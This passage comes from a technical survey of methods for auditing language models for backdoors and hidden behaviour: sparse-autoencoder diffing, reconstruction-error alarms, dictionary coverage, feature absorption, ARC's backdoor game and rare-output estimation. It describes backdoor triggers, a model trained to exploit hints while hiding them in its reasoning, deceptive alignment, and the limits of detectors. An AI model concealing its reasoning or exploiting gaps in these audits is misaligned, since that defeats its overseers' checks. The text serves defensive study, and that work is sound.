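With a working trigger, the comparison becomes much more precise. This is how *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* found the features that several kinds of backdoor share. The researchers ran the same triggered prompts through a clean and a backdoored model, passed both sets of activations through one public SAE, and calculated each feature's average change:

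Δ_i = average of (z_i in the backdoored model − z_i in the clean model)

Because both models receive the same text, a feature that only recognizes the trigger's words should largely cancel out. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of them reduced the success of a separate backdoor, which made the model misclassify a text's sentiment, by 96 percent. The effects were weaker for a version that the researchers planted by editing weights directly.

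This procedure assumes that the auditor has a clean model, a backdoored model and the backdoor's trigger. An auditor could meet these conditions by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the clean model, and then use the resulting features to examine the suspect model. In a similar test, the study trained a classifier on clean and triggered prompts from a single jailbreak backdoor and applied it unchanged to other backdoors.

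The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a higher score than a random clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the classifier averaged between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. That is too low to monitor for rare triggers. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that caught half the triggered prompts at an AUROC of 0.81 would also flag about 11 percent of clean ones, so almost every alarm would be false if one prompt in a million were triggered.

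### Reconstruction error as an alarm

Auditors can also use what a replacement fails to copy. Suppose they train a transcoder T on the clean model and then run it on the suspect. If fine-tuning has added a computation that T never learned, its error should rise. The simplest measure is

rise = ‖y_suspect − T(x_suspect)‖ − ‖y_clean − T(x_clean)‖

where x and y are a layer's input and output in each model. The auditor needs no feature for the new behavior, and no label. There is even a theorem in which disagreement with a learned stand-in exposes a trigger, though its assumptions are much stricter than an audit of a language model can guarantee.

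The reconstruction error likely contains useful information. Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's activations with approximations built from the base model's, and measured how far the output remained from the real chat model's. Adding all the crosscoder's chat features closed 59 percent of the gap over full responses. Combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more. On the first nine tokens, the crosscoder's features did far better than the error, so the crosscoder captured how the chat model begins an answer better than how it continues.

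In *Believe it or Not*, a 2026 workshop paper, Singhal and Kumar (a different Kumar) tried such an alarm on Gemma 3 1B. They used reinforcement learning to make the model exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing other reasons for its answers. The resulting model answered 98 percent of questions correctly with hints and 38 percent without, and never mentioned a hint in its reasoning. They then applied cross-layer transcoders trained on the original model to the new one.

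The error showed new computation concentrated in layers 20 to 23, without retraining of the transcoders. Two features were active on every tested prompt in the new model and never in the original. An auditor who knew nothing about the hints would have learned from these results that the model had changed and roughly where.

But training had also changed the format of the answers, and this triggered the warning too. The part of the signal specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change, and the transcoders could not separate it from the rest. A model with the new format and no hidden behavior might have looked almost as suspicious.

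The same problem weakens Singhal and Kumar's strongest claim. They found that the rise in error was almost identical for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971, and concluded that the model had learned a general way of concealing hints. But if harmless format changes account for most of the rise, those changes alone could produce a correlation that high. A model trained to use the new format without exploiting hints would be a better control, because an auditor could subtract its error from the suspect model's and see whether any remained.

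## Which concepts a dictionary of a given size contains

Model diffing requires a clean model for comparison, and an auditor often has none. The alternative is to explain the whole model. If a dictionary has a feature for every concept the model uses, and someone has checked every feature, then nothing dangerous can remain hidden. This coverage argument is attractive because it would let an auditor clear a model without knowing what to look for. It depends on several premises:

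- Every concept the model uses corresponds to a direction that a sparse dictionary can learn.
- The dictionary has enough features, and its training text enough variety, to include all of these concepts.
- Each feature is active whenever its concept is present.
- The labels are accurate, and any dangerous behavior involves a feature whose label looks dangerous.

Gaperon's backdoor shows that a behavior can occur without a suspicious label, since a feature for French looks harmless in a bilingual model. Even an auditor looking only for suspicious concepts needs a dictionary that contains them.

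### Why rare concepts lose

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating a fixed number of features. In the simplest case, concept i is present in a share p_i of activations and adds a vector at right angles to those of all other concepts. Let s_i be the squared length of that vector. Without a feature for the concept, the SAE has a squared error of s_i whenever the concept is present. With one, the error is zero, but the loss includes the sparsity penalty λ for an active feature. Adding the feature therefore lowers the average loss by

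p_i (s_i − λ)

Michaud and colleagues give every concept the same effect, s_i = 1, so an SAE with N features does best when it represents the N most frequent concepts.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and two concepts both have an effect of 1, but one occurs in 1 of 1,000 activations and the other in 1 of 10 million. A feature for the common concept lowers the loss by 0.0009, and a feature for the rare one lowers it by 0.00000009, one ten-thousandth as much. For its feature to lower the loss as much as the common one's, the rare concept would need a vector about 95 times as long.

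The rare concept may not get a feature even after the common one has its own. If a second feature captured some nuance of the common concept and lowered the loss by just 0.01 whenever that concept occurred, the average loss would fall by 0.00001, which is still more than 100 times the reduction from a feature for the rare concept.

Some common concepts could use up many features in this way. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of features divided the circle into smaller and smaller arcs. They then simulated a dictionary in which the most frequent concept behaved like this and every other concept needed one feature. With 100 million features, the dictionary covered only 3 million concepts.

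They do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they also varied the points' distance from the center, which they consider more realistic, extra features stopped helping after about two per dimension. The simulation therefore shows that the training loss can permit wasted features, but it does not estimate how many real dictionaries contain.

Training also makes rare concepts harder to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, for an isolated feature, the average ordinary gradient update is proportional to how often the feature is active. The rare concept in the example would get updates 10,000 times smaller for the same error. The proposed remedy is a training rule that divides out the frequency.

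No training rule helps if the concept never appears in the training data. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, give the probability of this for a concept with frequency p and a set of U independent activations:

(1 − p)^U

A concept that occurs in 1 in 10 million activations has about a 14 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 20 million. This estimate is rough because it assumes the activations are independent, and activations from the same text are correlated. Repeating the same activations trains the SAE further on the concepts they contain but can't add a missing one.

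### The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) measured how a concept's frequency affects whether a dictionary includes it. The Anthropic researchers trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. To test for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

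Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But even in their largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. That dictionary had eleven features where the smallest had a single San Francisco feature. This would be expected if using features for finer distinctions within common concepts leaves fewer for rarer concepts.

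They then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), and counted how often each concept's name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The chance that a dictionary included a concept passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the dictionary's number of live features. A feature counted as live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

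| Features in the dictionary | Share not live | Live features | Approximate frequency for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

All three dictionaries would almost certainly include the common concept from the earlier example. The rare concept, at 1 in 10 million, would have roughly even odds of appearing in the largest dictionary and poor odds of appearing in the other two.

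The count of live features may be too low. A feature that responds to something occurring once in 10 million tokens has about a 37 percent chance of staying off throughout a sample of that size. Some features that seemed dead may therefore represent very rare concepts, although this is unlikely to explain most of the 65 percent.

Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion live features to contain a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The same reasoning gives no sufficient size for a secret trigger that is absent from the auditor's text.

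The rule comes from concepts expressed by a single unambiguous word, so it may not hold for abstract ones such as deception. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in Sonnet's training data or in the SAEs' data mattered more, because the two were so similar. The Gaperon experiments suggest that the SAE's data matters, since SAEs trained on more triggered text usually produced better detectors for the same model.

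A dictionary can represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Such a combination may preserve a rare concept in the reconstruction, but an auditor who reads the feature labels one at a time won't find it.

### Enough features for every concept

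Auditors have to choose a dictionary's size without knowing how many features the model contains, a problem *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out. In synthetic data the number of features is known, so researchers can test a dictionary of exactly the right size.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Individual directions were active with frequencies from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. The researchers trained SAEs with 3,200 features and the correct level of sparsity. All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

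The dictionary's design also affected which directions it recovered. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, which shows that the problem was solvable. Another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about two thirds of the variance. The other designs had found different directions that reconstructed the activations fairly well. An auditor of a real model would see the fairly good reconstruction but would have no list of true directions to check the dictionary's directions against.

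Larger dictionaries also need more varied training data. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B with dictionaries of about 16,000 to 128,000 features. At the largest training budget, reconstruction improved little beyond 20 million different activations for the smallest dictionary and 160 million for the largest, or about 1,200 per feature in both cases. This fits the reasoning of Templeton and colleagues that the data needed should grow in proportion to the number of features if the training data must include each concept a fixed number of times.

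Koriagin and colleagues recommend storing only this many activations and reusing them, which cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 in their tests with little loss of quality. The recommendation needs care in an audit because they chose the cutoff by explained variance, which a rare concept hardly affects. A concept that occurs once in 100 million activations would be absent from a set of 20 million about 82 percent of the time, but would almost certainly appear in the full 1.28 billion. A dictionary of 16,000 features would have no room for such a concept anyway, so storing fewer activations would matter more if an auditor were training a dictionary to catch rare concepts.

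### What remains unexplained

In the same experiments, doubling the size of the dictionary raised explained variance by only about 2 to 3 percentage points at the largest training budget. The fitted curve levels off at 76 percent, which implies that about a quarter of the variance would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became.

This ceiling applies to SAEs with 32 active features per token. Another design, with about 100 active features, reached 76 percent with a dictionary of only 32,000. Part of the remainder therefore comes from describing each token with so few features, and an auditor can reduce it by using more.

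Another part may not consist of missing features at all. Engels and colleagues divided the error into two components. They found the linear map B that best predicts the error from the original activation x, and called whatever it failed to predict the nonlinear error:

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

This component stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, while the linear component shrank. If larger dictionaries keep learning new features, those features must have come mostly from the linear component.

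Engels and colleagues tested this interpretation by training a new SAE on each component of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear component left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the SAE trained on the other component, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on interpretability. A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear component almost unchanged.

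The two SAEs differ only modestly, which is weak evidence that the components differ in kind. But the model does use the nonlinear component, since leaving it out made next-token predictions worse roughly in proportion to the component's size.

The shape of a layer's activations may explain why some error persists. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analyzed 844 public SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. They describe the reconstruction loss for a dictionary of n features, with k active at a time, as

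L(n, k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but B(k) remains however large the dictionary is. The rate α varied across layers, and geometric measures of the activations predicted it better than depth alone.

Experiments on synthetic data varied two properties of the activations separately. Larger dictionaries reduced error less when the activations varied in more independent ways. When the activations lay on a more strongly curved surface, more error remained at the largest dictionary size, which makes sense because a few straight directions approximate a curve poorly. The evidence for an error floor in the Gemma models is weaker, because only a few layers had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate it.

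These results cast doubt on the premise that a dictionary can learn every concept as a separate direction. They don't show that what the dictionary misses is dangerous, but an auditor can't assume that a larger dictionary will eventually capture it, or that a good result at one layer applies to the next.

### Dictionaries trained for rare concepts

An auditor can make rare concepts more common in the dictionary's training data instead of enlarging the dictionary. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained specialized SAEs this way in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They started with about 9,200 tokens of physics text, used a search model to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general web collection, and continued training an ordinary SAE on the result. If a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens overall but once in 10,000 in the retrieved text, the benefit of giving it a feature rises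 a thousandfold.

The specialized SAE's features promoted a much larger share of the rare words in physics papers than the features of an SAE trained further on the general collection. Results were similar for toxic text. The researchers also used specialized SAEs to remove gender information from a classifier of professions, starting from just five example biographies, and reported a 12.5 percent increase in accuracy for the group on which the classifier was least accurate.

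Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss so that examples with large errors count for more. For N examples with losses L_i, the tilted loss is

(1/t) log((1/N) Σ_i e^(t L_i))

As t approaches zero, the tilted loss approaches the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 999 examples have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 1. The average is 0.1009, so the badly reconstructed example raises the average by only 0.0009. With t = 10, the tilted loss is about 0.32, and reducing it substantially requires reconstructing that example better. However, the tilted loss favors broader features, which give less precise control over individual concepts.

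Specialized dictionaries are useful when an auditor can name a topic, such as biological weapons or fraud, and find text about it. They do not make the coverage argument work, because its appeal was that the auditor would not need to know what to look for. The tilted loss can't help with a secret trigger either unless the trigger appears in the training text. Even then, it would also give more weight to unusual examples unrelated to safety.

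### Features that stay off when they should be active

A dictionary can contain the right feature and still mislead an auditor. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included a component for the initial S.

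The researchers confirmed that the model used this component to name the word's first letter. Switching off the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to do so, but the effect was no longer significant when they first removed the S component from the feature's direction.

In feature absorption, the feature for a specific concept also represents a more general one, and the general concept's own feature stays off whenever the specific feature is active. This follows from the sparsity penalty. In a toy model, a general concept is present in 25 percent of inputs and a specific one in 5 percent, and the specific concept never occurs without the general one. If each feature is active whenever its concept is present, an input activates 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 features on average. With absorption, the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the reconstruction is still perfect. Training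 therefore favors absorption, even though the general feature then misleadingly stays off in some inputs that contain its concept.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity could reduce absorption but did not eliminate it. More varied data may not help. Koriagin and colleagues found that absorption increased as the data became more varied in two of the three dictionary sizes they checked.

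Spot checks can easily miss gaps in what a feature detects. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, gives the example of a "starts with S" feature that works on 95 percent of relevant words and fails on an arbitrary 5 percent. An auditor who tried 20 relevant words at random would have about a 36 percent chance of seeing no failure.

Absorption makes a checklist of labels unreliable because the feature for a general concept can stay off in specific cases of that concept, and those may be the cases the auditor cares about. Suppose a dictionary has a "deception" feature and a narrower one for falsified test results, which an automatic labeler has called "test results". When the model falsifies a result, the deception feature may stay off. An auditor who checked every label would then find the deception feature inactive and only "test results" active. The evidence so far comes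 mainly from spelling, so nobody knows how often this happens with deception, but the cause applies to any concept with common special cases.

Linear probes identified first letters better than any of the SAEs did. An auditor who already suspects deception can therefore train a probe as a second check.

### How far to trust the labels

Researchers usually score each label automatically by how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature will be active. A high score seems to show that the SAE has found a meaningful concept.

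Korznikov and colleagues tested this assumption by training SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. One version fixed the directions that features write at random values. Another did the same with the encoder's weights, which largely determine when a feature is active. A third let each direction move, but only within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Their scores were also close on tests of whether a few features could identify a concept (0.69 compared with 0.72) and whether editing features changed the intended fact (0.73 compared with 0.72).

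The version with limited movement is a weaker control than it seems, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a direction can turn substantially toward almost any target while staying within 37 degrees of where it started. These SAEs could therefore still learn a good deal. Even so, the result shows that such scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. A feature may be active in a pattern that people can describe even if the model doesn't use that direction.

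*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found problems in SAEBench. Two of the six tests it examined measure whether removing selected features has the intended effect, and these could give SAEs worse scores the longer they trained. When Chanin compared four similar SAE designs, only 7 of 34 measures reliably told them apart, and four of those were simple measures of reconstruction.

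The automated label score was repeatable, averaging 0.839 over five runs on the same SAE with a standard deviation of 0.004. But Chanin could not check it against known features, because the synthetic data with known features contained no language to label. The random baselines also suggest that the score does not quite measure what an auditor needs.

Even a good label may describe only a feature's strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues' best-known example was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects that most of this feature's activations are on text unrelated to the bridge, and that naming features after their strongest examples creates a false sense of security.

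### When the relevant concepts are common

A defender of dictionaries can reply that an audit needs concepts such as deception, sabotage and flattery, which people write about often, rather than a feature for every London borough. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and backdoors in code, and artificially changing such features altered Sonnet's answers in the expected ways.

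The reply is correct for a flaw that affects much of what a model does. In the 2025 auditing game, features for reward-model biases were active in more than 90 percent of ordinary chats, so an auditor could have found them by reading a short list. A dictionary of moderate size is likely to include a concept that occurs this often, provided the concept is active in the text used to train the dictionary.

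The reply is much less convincing when the auditor wants to conclude that a model is safe. Text about deception is common, but a particular model's plan to deceive its developer may be rare, so a dictionary might represent the topic well without having a feature for the plan. Absorption can also hide specific cases of a common concept.

Templeton and colleagues caution against reading much into the existence of these features, because a model can represent lying without being disposed to lie. The auditor has to learn when each feature is active and what effect it has. If the model deceives people only after a secret trigger, prompts without that trigger will not reveal the deception, even if the dictionary is complete and perfectly labeled.

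## What can be proved about detecting a hidden trigger

Auditors cannot show that a dictionary is complete, so they might look for a mathematical guarantee instead. Several kinds exist, but each depends on assumptions that a large language model with a deliberately chosen trigger does not meet.

### What random tests guarantee

The simplest guarantee comes from random testing. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that n independent tests all pass is

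(1 − p)^n

The chance of seeing no failure in n tests equals 0.05 when the failure rate p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor who sees no failure in n tests can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor needs about three million tests without a failure. Even that rate can matter in a popular product. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that gives a harmful answer to one query in a million would give about one a day if it received a million queries daily.

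The bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Three million prompts from ordinary traffic would almost certainly not include the nine-token Latin phrase that triggers Gaperon's backdoor, and the bound would be correct for that traffic. But an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every prompt, so the failure rate on the attacker's prompts can be close to 100 percent. Testing random strings would not help the auditor either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^45 sequences of nine tokens.

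### A game between an attacker and a defender

A developer who cannot find the trigger in advance might still recognize it when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment. Their game uses functions that answer 0 or 1, like a filter that accepts or rejects a request:

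1. The attacker chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. A random draw from the ordinary inputs determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but it may disagree on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random ordinary input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to tell which.

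The defender has a full description of the function it received and can collect that function's outputs on random ordinary inputs, but it never gets the other function for comparison.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before learning it. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single special input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could choose the f whose special input is x*, and an f* whose special input is a different random one. The defender would then always receive a function with one special input, together with an unrelated random input, so no strategy could do better than guessing.

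### Learning a stand-in that lacks the trigger

Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

For example, the VC dimension is 2 for the class of functions that output 1 for numbers inside some interval and 0 for numbers outside it. Given any two numbers, some interval contains both, another contains neither, and others contain only the smaller or only the larger, so all four patterns are possible. Given any three numbers, no interval contains the smallest and the largest but not the middle one, so that pattern is impossible.

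Classes with a low VC dimension are easier to learn because a few examples rule out most of the patterns. A classic result in learning theory is that if a class has VC dimension d, a learner given m − 1 random examples can predict the answer for another random input with an error rate of at most d/m.

The defender trains such a learner on the received function's answers to ordinary inputs, then uses the resulting stand-in to predict the answer to the suspicious input. If the function's actual answer differs from the prediction, the defender flags the input. This method can detect the trigger only if the stand-in fails to copy it, whereas an auditor who reads features wants a stand-in that copies everything the model does.

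Suppose the VC dimension is 100, the defender collects about 10,000 examples, and the attacker has altered one input in a million. If the function is clean, a false alarm requires a wrong prediction, which happens at most 1 percent of the time (100/10,000).

If the function is altered, the probability that the sample includes an altered input is at most 10,000 × 0.000001 = 1 percent. If it includes none, the examples are the same as the original function would have given, so the stand-in predicts the *original* function's answer to the trigger. The trigger is a random ordinary input, so the 1 percent error rate applies to it too. The defender therefore flags the trigger at least 98 percent of the time.

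A larger sample would make the stand-in more accurate, but it would also be more likely to include altered inputs. With a million examples, the error rate would be at most 0.01 percent, but the sample would contain up to one altered input on average, and the stand-in might learn the alteration. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by building many stand-ins from separate samples and taking a majority vote, so a few contaminated samples do no harm. In their proof, each sample has about 1/(5ε) examples, which is 200,000 here. With enough votes, the defender wins about 99.85 percent of the time.

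In general, the highest confidence that any defender can guarantee is

1 − Θ(dε)

or one half, from guessing, if that is higher. The symbol Θ hides a constant factor. The altered share ε must therefore be small compared with 1/d. If d is 100 and the attacker may alter 1 percent of inputs, a sample that usually avoids altered inputs can have only a few dozen examples, too few to learn the class.

No cleverer strategy would help in this case. Since d is 100, there are 100 inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. Suppose these are the only ordinary inputs, all equally likely. The attacker can change the answer to one of them, which is 1 percent of the total, and the original answer can't be worked out from the other 99.

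### Why the theorem does not protect a language model

The VC dimension of a neural network typically grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters. Suppose a language model has a VC dimension of 10 billion. If the attacker has altered one input in a million, dε is 10,000, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than guessing.

A much rarer trigger would satisfy the condition, and a secret phrase may well be that rare. But by the same formula, the stand-in would need a trillion examples to reach an error rate of 1 percent. The learner in the proof also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that any efficient learning algorithm can replace that learner, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. But nobody has such an algorithm for everything a large network can compute. Real networks often learn from far fewer examples than their VC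 dimension suggests, so the strategy might work in practice, though without the guarantee.

False alarms would also be a problem, as they are for other detectors of rare triggers. The trigger appears half the time in the game, but it would be so rare in a real service that nearly every alarm would be false, even at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Language models can also phrase a harmless answer in many ways, so a stand-in's answer would often differ from the original's even without a trigger.

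A real attacker would choose the trigger deliberately. If it is unlike anything in the defender's sample, the theorem gives no bound on the stand-in's error on that input, so a disagreement might mean only that the input is unusual. Christiano and colleagues also prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain hidden triggers, even given the full model and the triggering input. Models can also be trained to defeat detectors that read their internal activity.

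The assumption of a random trigger is also doubtful when there is no attacker. ARC studied the game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment. Its *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes this as the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training in order to be uncooperative later. In that case, the model's architecture and training determine when it misbehaves. Christiano and colleagues consider a learned stand-in an unsatisfying defense against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process produced the deception and might produce it again in the stand-in.

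Unlike the defender in the game, a developer has access to the training data and the whole training process. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying games in which the defender also has this information, but they do not prove that it would be enough to detect the trigger.

### Detecting a trigger from the mechanism

For some simple functions, the defender can skip the stand-in and look at how the function computes its answer. In a decision tree, an input passes through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that, if all inputs are equally likely, a defender can detect the trigger by counting the questions an input passes through.

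Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves. About one random input in a million reaches a given leaf that is 20 questions deep, so at most about 0.1 percent of random inputs reach any leaf at least that deep.

Suppose the attacker may change the model's output on at most one input in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. Let the trigger reach a leaf at depth a in the original tree and at depth b in the altered one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and these inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total, so a + b must be at least 40. Because the trigger is random, a is almost certainly below 20, so b is almost certainly above 20. The defender flags any input that takes 20 or more questions. The chance of missing a trigger is at most about 0.1 percent, as is the chance of flagging a normal input.

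An auditor hopes to use features in a similar way, to find a part of the mechanism that is active on the trigger and inactive on nearly everything else. Christiano and colleagues think such defenses may carry over better to deceptive alignment because they do not depend on learning a second model. But few examples exist, and checking each part separately may not be enough. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a one-input trigger in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a search for gates with unusual inputs would find none.

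### Turning an explanation into a proof

Before anyone uses a model, a developer may also want a guarantee that covers every possible input. Running the model on all of them would provide one, but this is feasible only for tiny models. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of how a model works to produce shorter proofs of such guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) summarizes the approach as a verifier program that takes a model's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance.

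The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, because the verifier checks everything against the weights. A poor explanation only weakens the bound. This is a major advantage over feature labels, which can mislead an auditor without warning.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each model had one layer with a single attention head, no MLP block, and activations of 32 numbers. They found that the attention head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number just below it, then copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

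One of their proofs uses the way the model divides into parts to avoid checking every input. For example, the model must be right on 7, 12, 40, 25 if it is right on a set of simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 7, 7, 40, 25 and 12, 12, 40, 25. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
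| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the explanation of attention and copying as well | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the verifier must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation, in which the unexplained parts take the values that would hurt the model's performance most. Suppose the explained part of a model scores the right answer 5 points above the best wrong answer, and each unexplained component could reduce that lead by 1 point. With three such components, the right answer still leads by at least 2 points. With six, the verifier cannot guarantee that the right answer wins, even if the six errors nearly always cancel out.

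Worst-case errors also multiply when the output of one component feeds into another. In one attempt, the researchers replaced several matrices with simpler approximations. The actual error in their combined effect was small, but the proof had to allow for a worst case that was orders of magnitude larger, which made the bound useless. This is a serious problem for any proof based on a replacement model, because a verifier would have to assume that the reconstruction error did as much damage as possible in every layer.

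Even a good accuracy bound may not rule out a trigger. A guarantee of 95.31 percent accuracy allows errors on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a trigger can be a single input. To rule one out, the bound would have to allow less than one error across all the inputs. In these experiments, only the proof that ran the model on every input could have shown whether it fails on a particular one.

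Later proofs cover only slightly more complicated tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks trained on operations such as combining two permutations, and used the resulting bounds to compare competing explanations of those networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) extended the idea to learned dictionaries. It identifies the main obstacle for larger models as the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers had so far done by hand. Automating that work would help, but the worst-case errors would still accumulate.

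### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Researchers who cannot prove that a behavior never occurs can try to estimate how often it does, with far fewer tests than random sampling needs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark for such estimates. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and simple random inputs, such as strings of Python tokens, and chose output tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model, and ran the model on about 4.3 billion inputs to learn the true probabilities.

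The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a search raises the frequency of an output from one in a million to one in ten. If every input that produces the output became 100,000 times as likely, each hit counts as 1/100,000. With 100 hits in 1,000 samples, the estimate is

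(100 × 0.00001) / 1,000 = 0.000001

This works only if the search finds an input that produces the output. If it finds none, the estimate is zero, which an auditor could easily mistake for a sign that the model is safe.

Wu and Hilton also tried methods that do not need to find such an input. One splits the model's final activations into two components and recombines components from different inputs, treating the two components as independent. This turns 65,000 real samples into over 4 billion artificial ones. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

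Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused this benchmark and found that the importance-sampling estimates were often zero for the rarest outputs. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their method approaches the rare output in stages. For example, it might keep the 10% of sampled activations that come closest to producing the output, generate similar ones, and repeat. Six stages would reach an event with a probability of one in a million. Its estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from one output token to another.

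Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors checking for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates. That makes sense when a missed failure would do much more harm than a false alarm, although a large overestimate would not help a developer compare two models. Their method also draws activations from a fitted distribution rather than from real inputs, and some of its worst underestimates occurred because that distribution made extreme activations too rare.

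Related methods now work on much larger models. Angell and colleagues estimated how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a request when it generates answers at random. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6 percent of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from only 500 answers by sampling from a version of the model steered to be unsafe and then correcting for the steering.

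*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used a staged method to estimate the probability of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the models' internals. The prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's token vectors, so the results do not indicate how often real users would see such answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated error rates between 0.1 and 0.01 percent to within about 1 percent of their value. Failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that all exceeded 99.9 percent accuracy.

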